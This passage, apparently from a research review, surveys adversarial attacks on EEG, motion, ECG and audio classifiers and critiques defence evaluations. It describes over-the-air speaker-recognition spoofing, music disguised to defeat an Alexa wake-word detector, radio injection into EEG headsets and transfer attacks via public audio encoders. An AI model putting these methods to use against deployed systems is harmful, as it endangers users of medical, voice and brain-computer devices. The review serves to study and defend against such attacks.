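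The loss is smallest when only the model changes, but the high success rates in that row, 84% to 90%, may only mean that the perturbation wiped out most of the information in the input. A classifier guessing at random among six activities would be wrong 83% of the time. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, fooled the attacker's own network every time on UCI but the other models only 7% to 44% of the time. In this test, the attacker altered 45 summary statistics computed from each window rather than the window itself, and it may be impossible to find a movement that produces the altered statistics.

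In the tests across sensor positions, Sah and Ghasemzadeh perturbed chest recordings and gave them to the ankle classifier. A real ankle device would receive ankle recordings, so an attacker would have to perturb those instead. The ankle classifier labelled only 18.75% of the chest recordings correctly before any attack. If every wrong label counted as a success, the success rate would start at about 81%, but the reported rates start at 0%. They presumably exclude the recordings that the classifier already got wrong, and so cover fewer than one recording in five.

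Sah and Ghasemzadeh suggest that attacks transfer between sensors that are close together on the body, such as wrist and chest. The targeted attacks fit this pattern, but closeness doesn't explain why untargeted attacks from the ankle reached a 98% success rate on the wrist. They also argue that transfer depends on how many features two classifiers share, which they measure by how well the target classifier labels the attacker's unaltered recordings. But targeted attacks from wrist to chest succeeded up to 80% of the time, although the chest classifier labelled only 23.58% of the wrist recordings correctly. The study tested only three pairs of positions, each in one direction, which is too few to confirm or rule out either explanation.

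The drop in attack success between datasets is much clearer. At a budget of 0.1, BIM fooled the attacker's own UCI network 87% of the time but the MHEALTH network only 0.2% of the time. Targeted attacks from Daily Log to UCI became less successful as the budget grew, falling from 11.7% at 0.1 to 4.2% at 0.9. A larger budget should help an attack that is really steering the target towards the chosen label, so most of those few successes were probably accidental.

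### How the two signals compare

A P300 trial in Liu and colleagues' data has 32 channels and 256 time steps, or 8,192 values, while a window from one accelerometer has 384. This gives an attacker more values to change, but only if the attacker can control the channels separately. When Liu and colleagues put the same signal on every EEG channel, the template lost much of its effect on P300 and all of its effect on two of the three motor imagery networks. Those networks probably rely on differences between electrodes, which a shared signal doesn't change.

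Even without an attacker, classifiers make many errors on people they weren't trained on. In Zhang and Wu's tests, EEGNet's accuracy on motor imagery was 67% for people in its training data and 45% for a new person, which FGSM lowered to 24%. For motion, the network trained on the second half of the people in UCI was 86% accurate on that half and 62% on the other. On Daily Log, accuracy fell from 86% to 34%, a loss as large as many of the attacks in this section caused. None of the studies measures differences between people in the same units as the perturbation, so the two can be compared only by their effect on accuracy. An attacker can benefit from these errors, because someone whose speller often picks the wrong letter has little reason to suspect tampering.

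*Brain-Hack* (Armengol-Urpi, Kovacs and Sarma, 2023) injected false EEG signals by radio. The structure of the EEG device picked up the transmissions, so the attack needed no access to the data. It worked on a research device, an open-source device and a consumer headband. The attack made a speller type any character the researchers wanted, crashed a drone and made a meditation program falsely report calm. The injected signals were imitation brain waves, not small perturbations computed against a classifier. A single transmitter reaches all the electrodes at once, so it would probably struggle to give each channel its own signal, as the stronger templates require.

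*Adversarial Stimuli* (2022) tested another physical attack, which disturbed what the user saw. In preliminary experiments, motor imagery performance fell for all participants. Because the brain produces the altered signal, checking the headset or its radio link would not reveal the attack.

Sah and Ghasemzadeh worked only with stored motion data. Their attacks on raw recordings could change the readings on each of the three axes independently, fifty times a second, which would be hard to do by physically shaking a person's watch.

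## Sound classifiers

A sound recording is also a time series, and a sound classifier gives each clip one label, such as the spoken command "stop", the class "siren" or the speaker's name. Researchers have tested attacks on audio systems with loudspeakers and human listeners since 2018, longer than they have run such tests for heartbeats, brain signals or motion. Audio therefore offers the best evidence on whether a perturbation can work outside a digital file and go unnoticed.

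In a 2018 precursor to the attacks on sound classifiers, Carlini and Wagner, whose image attack Chen and colleagues later adapted to ECGs, perturbed recordings so that a speech-to-text network transcribed them as a sentence the attacker chose. *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018) classes this as a white-box attack on DeepSpeech, a recurrent network. The attack succeeded every time, but transcription differs from classification. A command classifier picks one of perhaps ten words, while *Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems* (2018) points out that a speech-to-text system has millions of possible outputs. The attacker has to produce a whole string of characters, so an attack can partly succeed. That paper's attack produced the exact target phrase only 35% of the time, although its transcripts were on average 89% similar to the target.

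### Samples, decibels and masking

Speech recordings often have 16,000 samples per second. A one-second command at that rate is about six times as long as the longest series in the 85-dataset UCR archive.

Audio researchers usually measure a perturbation by its signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) in decibels, which equals 20 · log₁₀(RMS of the clip / RMS of the perturbation), where RMS is the root-mean-square amplitude. If a clip with samples between −1 and 1 has an RMS of 0.1, and the attacker changes every sample by 0.0025, the SNR is 20 · log₁₀(0.1 / 0.0025), or about 32 decibels. The usual UCR budget is 20 decibels, which allows a perturbation four times as large relative to the signal.

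Some studies compare peaks instead, which puts the same perturbation 20 · log₁₀(0.5 / 0.0025), or about 46 decibels, below the clip. The reported level is 14 decibels lower, although the perturbation sounds the same.

Neither figure is a good measure of what people hear, because a loud sound can hide a quieter one at a nearby frequency. MP3 compression uses this effect, called masking, to discard detail that listeners won't miss. *Inaudible Adversarial Perturbations for Targeted Attack in Speaker Recognition* (2020) describes how an attacker can also use masking. The attacker cuts the clip into short frames, measures the power at each frequency, and keeps only the loudest audible peak in each narrow band. The attacker then uses these peaks to calculate a masking threshold, the level below which another sound at a given frequency would be inaudible.

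Li, Qu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Music*, turn the threshold into a penalty:

penalty = average over frequencies of max( perturbation level − threshold, 0 )

If the threshold at some frequency is 40 decibels, a perturbation of 35 decibels at that frequency adds nothing to the sum, while one of 46 decibels adds 6. The perturbation can therefore be strong during a loud vowel but must be almost silent in a pause, whereas an L∞ budget allows the same change in both places.

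### Spoken commands and street sounds

Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018), in *Did you hear that?*, attacked a small convolutional network that recognised one-second commands such as "yes", "no" and "stop" with 90% accuracy. The attacker saw the network's scores but not its parameters. They believed that gradients could not pass through the step that converts sound to frequency features, so they used a genetic algorithm. It starts with many copies of a clip, each with random noise on some samples, and favours the copies with the highest score for the target word. It then mixes pairs of these copies, adds a little new noise and repeats the process up to 500 times. (Later attacks do compute gradients through this conversion.)

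For each of 500 clips, the researchers tried to make the classifier output each of the nine other commands. Of these 4,500 attempts, 87% succeeded, with a median time of 37 seconds. The noise affected only the lowest 8 of each sample's 16 bits, so a sample could change by at most 255 on a scale that runs to 32,768. A change of that size is 42 decibels below the loudest sound the file can hold, but only 22 below the peak of a word recorded at a tenth of full volume.

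Twenty-three listeners labelled 1,500 of the successful clips. They chose the original word 89% of the time and the attacker's word 0.6% of the time. The study gives no error rate for unaltered clips, so some of the remaining answers may be ordinary mishearings. In a similar test for *SirenAttack* (2019), no participant heard the attacker's word in any altered command.

In *Universal Adversarial Audio Perturbations*, Abdoli, Hafemann and colleagues (2019) computed universal perturbations for UrbanSound8K, a collection of 8,732 environmental sound clips, each up to about three seconds long, in ten classes including sirens, drilling and gunshots. They used the network's gradients to compute each perturbation from 1,000 training clips and tested it on 874 others.

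The table shows the untargeted success of two attack methods on the test clips. The greedy method is the usual clip-by-clip search. The penalty method works on batches of clips and minimises the sum of the perturbation's loudness and a term that stays positive until the network gives a wrong label by a set margin.

| Network | Greedy method | SNR | Penalty method | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1D CNN Rand | 41.2% | 25.2 dB | 87.6% | 20.4 dB |
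| 1D CNN Gamma | 73.7% | 22.9 dB | 85.8% | 20.6 dB |
| ENVnet-V2 | 66.9% | 25.0 dB | 83.1% | 18.7 dB |
| SincNet | 88.6% | 24.0 dB | 91.9% | 30.0 dB |
| SincNet+VGG19 | 83.8% | 26.4 dB | 86.5% | 23.6 dB |

The penalty method outperformed the greedy method on all five networks. On four of them its perturbation was also louder, which probably explains part of its lead. On SincNet it did slightly better with a perturbation 6 decibels quieter. The greedy method's worst result was on 1D CNN Rand, where its perturbation fooled the network on 91% of the training clips but only 41% of the test clips, which looks like overfitting.

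An attacker needs little data. On average, perturbations computed from a single clip changed the label that 1D CNN Gamma assigned to 70% of the test clips, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 18.5 decibels. Abdoli and colleagues consider ratios above roughly 20 decibels acceptable, but a steady noise 20 decibels below speech is easy to hear whenever the speaker pauses.

### From the file to the room

*AS2T* (2022) identifies three sources of distortion in attacks played through the air: background noise, echoes, and the loudspeaker and microphone, which both strengthen some frequencies and weaken others. If a perturbation is 0.01, −0.01, 0.01, −0.01, and a wall returns it one sample later at 80% strength, the microphone receives the sum, 0.01, −0.002, 0.002, −0.002, so most of the perturbation cancels out. A real room adds many such echoes at different delays. Engineers summarise them in the room's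 impulse response, the sequence a microphone would record after a single sharp click.

Xie, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Real-time, Universal, and Robust Adversarial Attacks Against Speaker Recognition Systems*, measured how much echoes alone reduce an attack's success. They attacked a neural network that identified 109 speakers with 92.8% accuracy. For each speaker, they computed a one-second perturbation, repeated for as long as necessary, that was meant to make the network identify anyone else as that speaker. They then simulated a room of 5 by 5 by 3 metres.

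| Perturbation's peak relative to the voice's | In the file | In the room, echoes ignored | In the room, echoes included in the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| −18.8 dB | 99.95% | 1.33% | 90.19% |
| −23.3 dB | 98.40% | not reported | 86.17% |
| −34.0 dB | 83.82% | not reported | 78.25% |

Echoes removed almost the whole effect of a nearly perfect attack on a classifier of 109 speakers, where random guessing would be right 0.9% of the time. The attacker recovered most of that effect by computing the perturbation over 100 simulated loudspeaker and microphone positions. The test used 20 new positions in the same room, so the attacker had to know the room's dimensions.

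The simulation is also easier for the attacker than the scenario Xie and colleagues describe, in which a hidden loudspeaker plays the perturbation while the victim talks. Their formula applies the same impulse response to the voice and the perturbation, as if both came from one place. In a real attack, the victim would stand away from the loudspeaker, so the two sounds would reach the microphone with different echoes.

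*Who is Real Bob?* (2019) describes attacks on speaker-recognition systems, mostly older statistical ones, by an attacker who saw only their scores. When the altered voices were supplied as audio files, 99% of attacks succeeded at an SNR of about 31 decibels. The researchers also played altered voices on a portable loudspeaker in a room 10 metres long and recorded them with an iPhone. For this test they used much louder perturbations, with an SNR of 6 to 10 decibels.

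| Distance | Attack success | Genuine speakers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| up to 1 m | 100% | 0% |
| 2 m | 70% | 5% |
| 4 m | 40% | 10% |
| 8 m | 10% | 32% |

The attack's perfect score at one metre came with a perturbation about 15 times stronger relative to the voice, as the SNR on this system had fallen from 31.5 to 7.8 decibels. At greater distances, even that wasn't enough to keep the score perfect. The recogniser got worse with distance too, but much more slowly than the attack did. Background noise also weakened the attack. At one metre, success fell to 57% with white noise at 60 decibels and to 20% at 65 decibels, about as loud as the voices.

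The researchers also attacked Microsoft's Azure speaker recognition, which returned no scores, using voices they had altered to fool one of their own systems. When submitted as files, 26 of 100 voices fooled Azure. The researchers played aloud only voices that had already worked as files, and 70% of these worked again, so about 18 of the original 100 would have worked both ways.

Li and colleagues disguised an audible attack as guitar music. They targeted the detector in an Amazon Echo that decides whether someone has said "Alexa". They had no access to it, so they built an imitation from Amazon's published descriptions and used it to compute the pitch and volume of each note, with simulated echoes included. Played near a real Echo, the music cut the detector's F1 score, which counts both missed words and false alarms, from 92.5% to 11.0%. Ordinary music at the same volume reduced the score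 less, so volume alone doesn't explain the result. This is one of the strongest physical results against a commercial classifier, though the disguise works only if people in the room find the music unremarkable.

### What listeners noticed

Three listening tests show how noticeable attacks are when they still work after the audio is played aloud. The table gives the share of answers in which people heard noise in a clip or didn't rate it as clean. The first two studies attacked transcription systems, but the listeners' task was the same.

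| Study | Unaltered | Attack for files | Attack for files, masked | Attack for playback | Attack for playback, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023) | 18% | 86% | 64% | 98% | 94% |
| *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019) | 6% | – | – | 100% | 83% |
| *Who is Real Bob?* | 10.7% | 20.2% | – | 84.8% | – |

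Masking made the perturbations built for playback harder to hear, but most people still heard them. The quiet clips in the last row, which listeners called noisy in only 20.2% of answers, had stopped working when the researchers played them aloud. None of these studies produced an attack that both worked when played aloud and went unnoticed by most listeners.

As with the altered ECGs, people could notice the noise and still understand the clip. The 25 listeners in the 2023 study could transcribe the altered speech. In *Who is Real Bob?*, listeners matched altered voices to the real speaker in 54.6% of answers, compared with 53.7% for unaltered voices. This comparison is not a demanding test, because listeners recognised even the unaltered voices only about half the time.

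*Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack* (2025) found that existing software measures of auditory similarity agreed poorly with listeners' judgements. The paper's own measure, trained to match those judgements, reached a rank correlation of 0.65 with them, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

### Current classifiers and pretrained encoders

Attacks made in audio files still work on today's larger and more accurate networks. *Exploiting Neural Audio Codec Latents for Adversarial Audio Attacks* (Bhattacharya, Krishnamurthy and Rattani, 2026) tested a transformer, a convolutional network and a speaker-verification network. Its own attack uses a trained generator to change a clip's compressed representation inside an audio codec, a program that compresses sound and rebuilds it. The table gives untargeted success rates.

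| Task and classifier | Accuracy before | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | Codec generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 spoken words, Audio Spectrogram Transformer | 98.4% | 45.7% | 77.6% | 96.6% |
| UrbanSound8K, CNN14 | 86.2% | 50.1% | 94.7% | 99.1% |
| Speaker verification, ECAPA-TDNN | 99.7% | 99.6% | 99.95% | 100% |

The generator takes less than 7 milliseconds per clip, compared with 6 to 66 seconds for Carlini–Wagner on these tasks. But Bhattacharya and colleagues report no SNR or listening test, and they limit the size of the change in the compressed representation rather than in the sound. The generator may have outperformed the other attacks by altering the clips more. PGD's modest results on the first two tasks don't show that the classifiers are robust, because each step was as large as the total change allowed, which left little room for fine adjustment.

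*Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization* (Mousavi, Sherafat and colleagues, 2026) reports a more careful test of three pretrained speech encoders. Each has roughly 300 million parameters, about 600 times as many as the ResNet in the first archive-wide study. Each encoder learns from large amounts of speech to turn a recording into features, and a small classifier trained on top labels the recording. The researchers fixed the SNR at 30 decibels and ran four white-box attacks on every clip, including one shaped to human hearing. They counted a clip as correct only if it was labelled correctly under all four attacks, which comes close to the strict definition of robust accuracy.

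| Encoder | Commands, original | Commands, attacked | Speakers, original | Speakers, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2 Large | 95.2% | 5.5% | 87.6% | 0.5% |
| HuBERT Large | 94.2% | 5.9% | 90.6% | 0.7% |
| WavLM Large | 96.1% | 7.5% | 94.3% | 0.8% |

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 30 decibels, the perturbation's RMS is about 3% of the signal's, a third of what the usual UCR budget allows. Size and pretraining didn't protect these models from an attacker who had their parameters.

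That attacker is now more plausible because many products reuse the same public encoders. Torp, Niyigaba and Breuer (2026), in *Concept-Based Adversarial Audio*, studied CLAP, a family of encoders trained to match sounds with written descriptions. They computed perturbations against four public versions at once, then tested them, without any queries, on larger systems related to CLAP in different ways. The table shows accuracy on ESC-50, a collection of 50 kinds of everyday sound, at an SNR of about 32 decibels.

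| System | Relation to the attacked encoders | Original | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four public CLAP encoders | The attack used their gradients | 83.8–93.3% | 2.3–3.3% |
| Audio Flamingo 1 | Contains one of them unchanged | 62.5% | 19.8% |
| Pengi | Trained a CLAP encoder further | 76.3% | 41.5% |
| Audio Flamingo 2 | Has its own, separately trained encoder | 49.3% | 41.0% |

Attacks do less damage to systems that share less with the encoders the attacker used. *SoundBreak* (2026) reports the same limit for models that answer questions about video, where perturbations that fooled one audio encoder 89% of the time transferred poorly to other architectures. An outsider therefore has much of the advantage of white-box access when a system uses a public encoder unchanged, but loses most of it if the system's encoder was trained separately.

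Torp and colleagues fooled Audio Flamingo 2 more often with new sounds than with perturbations of existing recordings. They generated sounds of the same kind as the original, such as a different gunshot, and kept those that CLAP misclassified. These changed 69% of the system's correct ESC-50 labels, compared with 18% for the perturbations. The researchers also played both kinds of attack through a small loudspeaker, outdoors in Hollywood and inside a car, and recorded the playback on an iPhone. In these recordings, the new sounds received the attacker's chosen label 18–19% of the time and the perturbations 1–12%.

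The new sounds are adversarial examples only if people still hear them as their original class, and no one has tested this. Two other neural networks were used to check them, and a sound passed if either network assigned it to its original class with at least 90% confidence. A generated gunshot that sounds like a hammer to people could pass this check, even though a classifier that labeled it a hammer would be correct.

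## What defences achieved and how far the tests of them can be trusted

Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters θ to lower its loss on the training series. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the most damaging altered version of each series instead. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, a study of image classifiers, write this as a minimisation over a maximisation:

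minimise over θ: Σ max J( f(x + δ; θ), y ), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The attacker maximises the loss J by choosing a perturbation δ within the budget, and the defender chooses parameters that minimise this worst-case loss. In practice, the defender attacks the current network on each batch of training series, updates the parameters on the altered series, and then has to attack again because the network has changed.

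Adversarial training is slow. If the attack is PGD with 40 steps, each series needs about 40 extra passes through the network per round. Han found that adversarial training on the UCR archive took 22 times as long as ordinary training for InceptionTime and 38 times as long for ResNet18.

Adversarial training uses PGD to approximate the worst-case perturbations because nobody can find them exactly, so a better attack may find perturbations that PGD missed. Boytsov and colleagues still call adversarial training arguably the only reliable defence, although it comes with no guarantee.

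Siddiqui and colleagues published an early benchmark for time series, *Benchmarking adversarial attacks and defenses for time-series data*, in 2020. Galib and Bashyal (2023) summarise its design in *On the Susceptibility and Robustness of Time Series Models*. The benchmark tested one classifier with FGSM, PGD and three black-box attacks, one of which was plain noise. The three defences all came from image research. They were adversarial training, a variant called TRADES that penalises differences between the outputs for the original and altered series, and feature denoising, which filters the signals inside the network.

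### How a network can look robust without being robust

Gradient masking occurs when a gradient attack fails because the gradient is uninformative, even though damaging perturbations exist. For example, a network could round every input value to the nearest 0.5 before classifying the series. A tiny change to a value usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and FGSM leaves the series unchanged. But an attacker who knows about the rounding can still push a value from 0.74 to 0.76, which changes the rounded value from 0.5 to 1.

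Boytsov and colleagues produced an extreme case of gradient masking by placing a small image-cleaning network in front of a trained classifier. They trained only the added network, very slowly, for at most one pass through the data. PGD with 50 steps and five restarts then reduced accuracy by only a few percent. When the attacker replaced the misleading gradient with a more useful approximation, nearly every attack succeeded. Nothing in the design obviously blocked gradients, so inspecting a network's architecture isn't enough to rule out masking.

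They then combined three such networks and had the system pick one at random for each query. On a standard image dataset, its accuracy was 90.8% under AutoAttack, a widely used package of attacks, but 18.2% under an attack designed to defeat this defence.

Some results show that an attack has missed perturbations that the budget allows:

- A one-step attack does more damage than an iterative attack with the same budget.
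- Accuracy under attack is higher than accuracy on unaltered data, although a perturbation of zero is always allowed.
- Accuracy rises when the budget grows, although every smaller perturbation is still allowed.
- An attack that sees only scores does more damage than one that has the gradients.

Masking can cause any of these, but so can a badly chosen step size.

### Two papers with warning signs

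The first sign appears in Galib and Bashyal's comparison. They attacked seven networks, most of them recurrent, that classify from EEG readings whether a person's eyes are open. The data came from a single 117-second recording. FGSM did more damage than BIM on all seven networks and more than PGD on five. The LSTM's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 58.5% under FGSM, 62.4% under PGD and 72.8% under BIM.

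The settings probably explain why BIM was weaker than FGSM. Budgets ranged from 0.1 to 0.3 and steps from 0.1 to 0.2, so a single step could use up the whole budget. Suppose both are 0.1 and a value starts at 0.5. A positive derivative takes it to 0.6, as FGSM would. If the derivative then turns negative, the next step takes it back to 0.5. The value can only alternate between the two, while smaller steps could have settled it at 0.56. Galib and Bashyal also tuned the settings separately for each attack, so FGSM may have had a larger budget. Both attacks start from the original series, so that doesn't explain the difference, although Galib and Bashyal suggest it makes BIM weak.

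Their test of adversarial training has a separate problem. They describe testing the retrained networks on the original perturbed test data, which they had computed against the old networks, whereas a real attacker would compute new perturbations. The retrained LSTM's almost complete recovery, to 81.3% under FGSM and 82.5% under BIM, therefore shows only how well old perturbations transfer to a new network.

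The other paper, *Making Brain-Computer Interfaces More Secure* (Chowdhury and Hossain, 2026), converted EEG recordings into spectrogram images, which show the strength of each frequency over time. It classified the images with a small convolutional network of its own and three established ones, and reports that its own network averaged 99.97% accuracy under FGSM.

| Network | Unaltered | "After attack" | FGSM, ε = 0.1 | FGSM, ε = 0.3 | FGSM, ε = 0.5 |
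|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SleepEEGNet | 24.9% | 1.4% | 44.7% | 26.0% | 24.0% |
| EEGNet | 42.4% | 5.3% | 50.8% | 34.4% | 31.4% |
| DeepConvNet | 47.7% | 6.2% | 99.4% | 95.2% | 90.5% |
| Their own network | 88.2% | 73.0% | 100.0% | 99.99% | 99.9% |

All four networks were more accurate under the weakest listed attack than on unaltered data, and DeepConvNet's accuracy doubled. These figures therefore can't be robust accuracies.

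The budgets lead to the same conclusion. The researchers scaled pixel values to between 0 and 1. If the budget of 0.5 is on that scale, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. A network has to give identical images the same label, so with four equally common classes its robust accuracy can't exceed 25%. An accuracy of 99.9% would then mean only that FGSM failed to find the grey image or anything like it.

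A confusion matrix labelled "Robust Model" suggests that the last three columns come from networks retrained on altered images. That would explain why they differ so much from the "after attack" column, a difference the paper doesn't discuss. It might also explain the near-perfect scores, because FGSM computes its perturbation from the true label, and a network trained on the altered images can learn to infer the label from the perturbation. Test data may also have leaked into training. The researchers averaged ten networks, each trained on nine tenths of the recordings. If they tested the average on those same recordings, most of the networks had already been trained on each one.

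The paper defines PGD but reports no results for it. At most, it shows that the network can label images altered by the attack it tested. It provides little evidence that the network would withstand a different attack, and even less that it would withstand an attacker who has to change the brain signal rather than the image made from it.

### What an adapted attack requires

To adapt an attack to a defence, the attacker uses full knowledge of the defence. If the defence uses random numbers, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. If a component has no useful gradient, the attacker substitutes a smooth approximation when computing the direction of each step. If a detector guards the classifier, the attacker adds the detector's score to the loss. Small steps, several starting points and a check with a black-box attack help to catch ordinary failures in the attack. Raising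 the perturbation budget until the attacker could erase the signal also helps, because an attack that still fails at that point is broken.

### Random changes against adversarial training

Han looked for a defence that costs less than adversarial training. Five of the methods alter every series before it reaches the network, both in training and in use:

- adding random amounts of up to ±1 to about three quarters of the values
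- setting about half the values to zero
- setting several short stretches to zero
- adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3
- smoothing the series

The Shuffle Defence picks one of these methods, or none, at random for each pass. The Average Defence trains six networks, one with each method and one with none, and averages their outputs. Han compared both with adversarial training and with defensive distillation, in which a second network learns from the first network's softened probabilities. The table shows InceptionTime's accuracy on the 128 UCR datasets, with a budget of 0.1 for the attacks that have one.

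| | No defence | Adversarial training | Distillation | Shuffle Defence | Average Defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 82.3% | 80.7% | 80.8% | 62.1% | 83.9% |
| FGSM | 48.6% | 57.9% | 48.0% | 58.9% | 62.9% |
| BIM | 45.3% | 57.7% | 48.3% | 53.9% | 54.3% |
| PGD | 43.7% | 53.8% | 45.7% | 54.3% | 55.9% |
| Gradient Method | 47.8% | 55.6% | 57.9% | 54.2% | 56.1% |
| SWAP | 46.3% | 50.9% | 58.0% | 57.3% | 58.1% |
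| Carlini–Wagner | 44.6% | 52.0% | 57.1% | 53.2% | 57.2% |
| Training time (no defence = 1) | 1 | 22 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 6.5 |

The Average Defence did better than adversarial training against every attack except BIM and took less than a third of the training time. It was also the only defence that raised accuracy on unattacked data. On a subset of the archive, ResNet18 kept at least 66.3% accuracy under each attack with the Average Defence, and at least 63.8% with adversarial training.

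But the comparison favours the Average Defence because it uses six networks against one. Han did not test an ensemble of six ordinary or six adversarially trained networks, which would have shown how much of the gain comes from the random changes. The adversarial training may also have been too weak. Han's PGD attack moved each value by 0.0005 per step, and the training version took 40 steps. If the step size was the same, the training perturbations reached only about 0.02, a fifth of the limit used in the later attacks on the network.

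The third advantage is randomness. Han's theoretical argument for these defences is that the attacker computes a gradient under one random change while the network classifies the series under another, so the gradient no longer matches the classification it is meant to alter. That explains why an ordinary gradient attack is misdirected, but it doesn't show that damaging perturbations are absent. The standard way to counter the randomness is to average the gradient over many random changes, and none of the six attacks is described as doing this. The accuracies of the two random defences are therefore looser upper limits than those for adversarial training, which has no such randomness.

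Han notes that attackers have broken distillation in image research. In the archive results, distillation raised InceptionTime's accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack by 12.5 points but lowered ResNet18's by 3.3.

### Defences for electrocardiograms

In *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*, Wiedeman and Wang (2024) observe that networks trained on the same task tend to learn the same weaknesses, so an attack that fools one member of an ensemble also fools the rest. They add a term to the training loss that makes it hard to predict one network's internal features from another's by linear regression. A second method gives each network a different set of frequencies. Neither method requires attacks during training. The first added about 10 minutes to roughly six hours of training per network, and the second added almost nothing.

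They also rebuilt the attacks to target all the networks in an ensemble at once. No other defence study discussed here describes such an adapted attack. The table shows accuracy on the 2017 PhysioNet recordings. Xintian Han and colleagues had used the limit of 10 for their smooth attack.

| Ensemble | Unaltered | PGD, limit 10 | PGD, limit 50 | PGD, limit 100 | Smooth attack, limit 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
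| Ordinary | 83.8% | 66.8% | 2.8% | 0.8% | 3.3% |
| Decorrelated | 84.4% | 68.2% | 15.1% | 3.5% | 12.1% |
| Decorrelated, split by frequency | 85.6% | 59.0% | 5.6% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Adversarially trained | 83.4% | 78.6% | 53.3% | 9.6% | 59.2% |
| Decorrelated and adversarially trained | 80.1% | 76.8% | 58.6% | 23.7% | 62.4% |

These results look much more believable than a score near 100%. Accuracy falls steadily as the limit rises and ends close to zero for the ordinary ensemble, so the attack was clearly working. Adversarial training provided most of the protection. Decorrelation helped against the larger attacks but could not replace it.

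Adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered single-lead recordings by almost nothing. On unaltered 12-lead recordings from the CPSC2018 collection, it lowered accuracy from 80.3% to 58.4%, which would make the classifier hard to use. Wiedeman and Wang suspect that their networks were too small to learn both the usual patterns and robust ones.

The paper's main argument for the methods that need less computation is that disagreement among the ensemble's members shows when a prediction is uncertain, so the system can pass the recording to a doctor. The score for this is how often a prediction is either right and confident or wrong and uncertain. Under PGD with a limit of 50, the ensemble with both methods scored 67.7%, compared with 57.2% for the adversarially trained ensemble and 17.5% for the ordinary one. However, the ensemble with both methods misclassified 94% of the recordings,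 so marking every one of its predictions as uncertain would have scored 94%. An attacker who knew about the check would also try to make the members agree on the wrong label.

Chen, Si and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of ECG Classification*, tried to limit how far a perturbation can grow inside the network. Their network, CASLCNet, ends in layers whose units compute a distance from a stored pattern w:

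u = ‖z − w‖∞ + b

Here z is the list of features entering the layer and b is a constant. If no feature moves by more than 0.1, the largest difference from w can't change by more than 0.1, so neither can u. Such a unit is called 1-Lipschitz, and a stack of them is too. But this limit covers only the last part of CASLCNet. The features come from ordinary convolutional layers, where a small change to the heartbeat can grow before it reaches that part, so the network as a whole has no guarantee. CASLCNet also uses a form of adversarial training and a module that suppresses features it treats as unreliable.

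The paper reports robustness scores of 91.03% on the MIT-BIH heartbeats and 83.01% on CPSC2018. Each score combines accuracy on unaltered data with average accuracy over a range of PGD budgets. The paper gives the largest budget for MIT-BIH as 0.3, but the reported score can be reproduced only by leaving out budgets above 0.1. Accuracy was 85.3% at 0.1, 53.3% at 0.2 and 23.2% at 0.3, and including the two larger budgets lowers the score to about 78%.

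The CPSC2018 results show clear signs of a failed attack:

| Attack on CASLCNet | Budget | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 84.9% |
| FGSM | 0.01 | 86.7% |
| PGD | 0.01 | 84.9% |
| BIM with momentum | 0.01 | 61.3% |
| PGD | 0.1 | 74.7% |

BIM with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, found many perturbations that PGD missed at the same budget. All of them are also allowed at a budget of 0.1, so the robust accuracy there is at most 61.3%, not 74.7%. CASLCNet's design could cause PGD to miss them, because the gradient of a distance unit passes through only the feature farthest from its stored value, and the suppression module makes a hard choice of class that has no useful gradient. An attack adapted to the design would smooth both. Until someone runs one, the score of 83% can't support the paper's claim that CASLCNet beats earlier defences by more than 30 points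 on this collection.

*CPR* (Jia and Liao, 2025) proposes a defence from the SCAR researchers. It trains one encoder to represent the heartbeat's waves and another to represent the background between them, and classifies from the first encoder's output. The table gives F1 scores on the PTB-XL hospital recordings.

| Defence | Unaltered | Smooth attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.796 | 0.532 |
| Denoising network (CardioDefense) | 0.801 | 0.384 |
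| Randomised smoothing | 0.802 | 0.632 |
| CPR | 0.793 | 0.632 |
| Training on the smooth attack | 0.795 | 0.712 |

CPR's advantage over randomised smoothing is speed, because it needs only one pass per recording, while smoothing classifies many noisy copies. CPR matches smoothing's measured F1 score but offers no certificate, although Jia and Liao write that it matches smoothing's "certified robustness". Their proof that the encoder ignores perturbations covers only a simplified linear encoder and perturbations outside the heartbeat's waves, so an attacker can change the waves instead.

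Adversarial training did better than CPR against the attack used in training and barely reduced performance on unaltered recordings. Jia and Liao think it requires too much computation, but the hospital only has to do that computation once, before the classifier goes into use. The table doesn't show whether adversarial training keeps its advantage against other attacks.

### Detecting the attack instead

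*ReLATE+* (Kocal, Gungor and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that is meant to detect attacks but leaves the classifier itself undefended. The system looks for unusual frequencies with a Fourier transform, which describes the whole series, and a wavelet transform, which can locate a short disturbance. It flags each series that deviates too far from clean training data. If less than 13% of an incoming dataset is flagged by both methods, the system treats the dataset as clean. If either method flags more than 87%, it treats the whole dataset as attacked.

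The system then estimates which family of attacks is being used, finds the most similar dataset in a library of earlier tests, and trains the three networks that were most robust on that dataset. Not having to train and attack all 14 candidate networks reduced computation by 78% on average.

On six multivariate datasets and seven attacks, the detector correctly recognised 40 of the 42 fully attacked datasets. It missed two, both attacked with DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the border between classes. The detector also correctly recognised five of the six clean datasets. The exception was BasicMotions, where the Fourier method flagged every clean series and, for five of the seven attacks, no attacked ones. The wavelet method masked this reversal on attacked data because the system uses the higher of the two methods' results.

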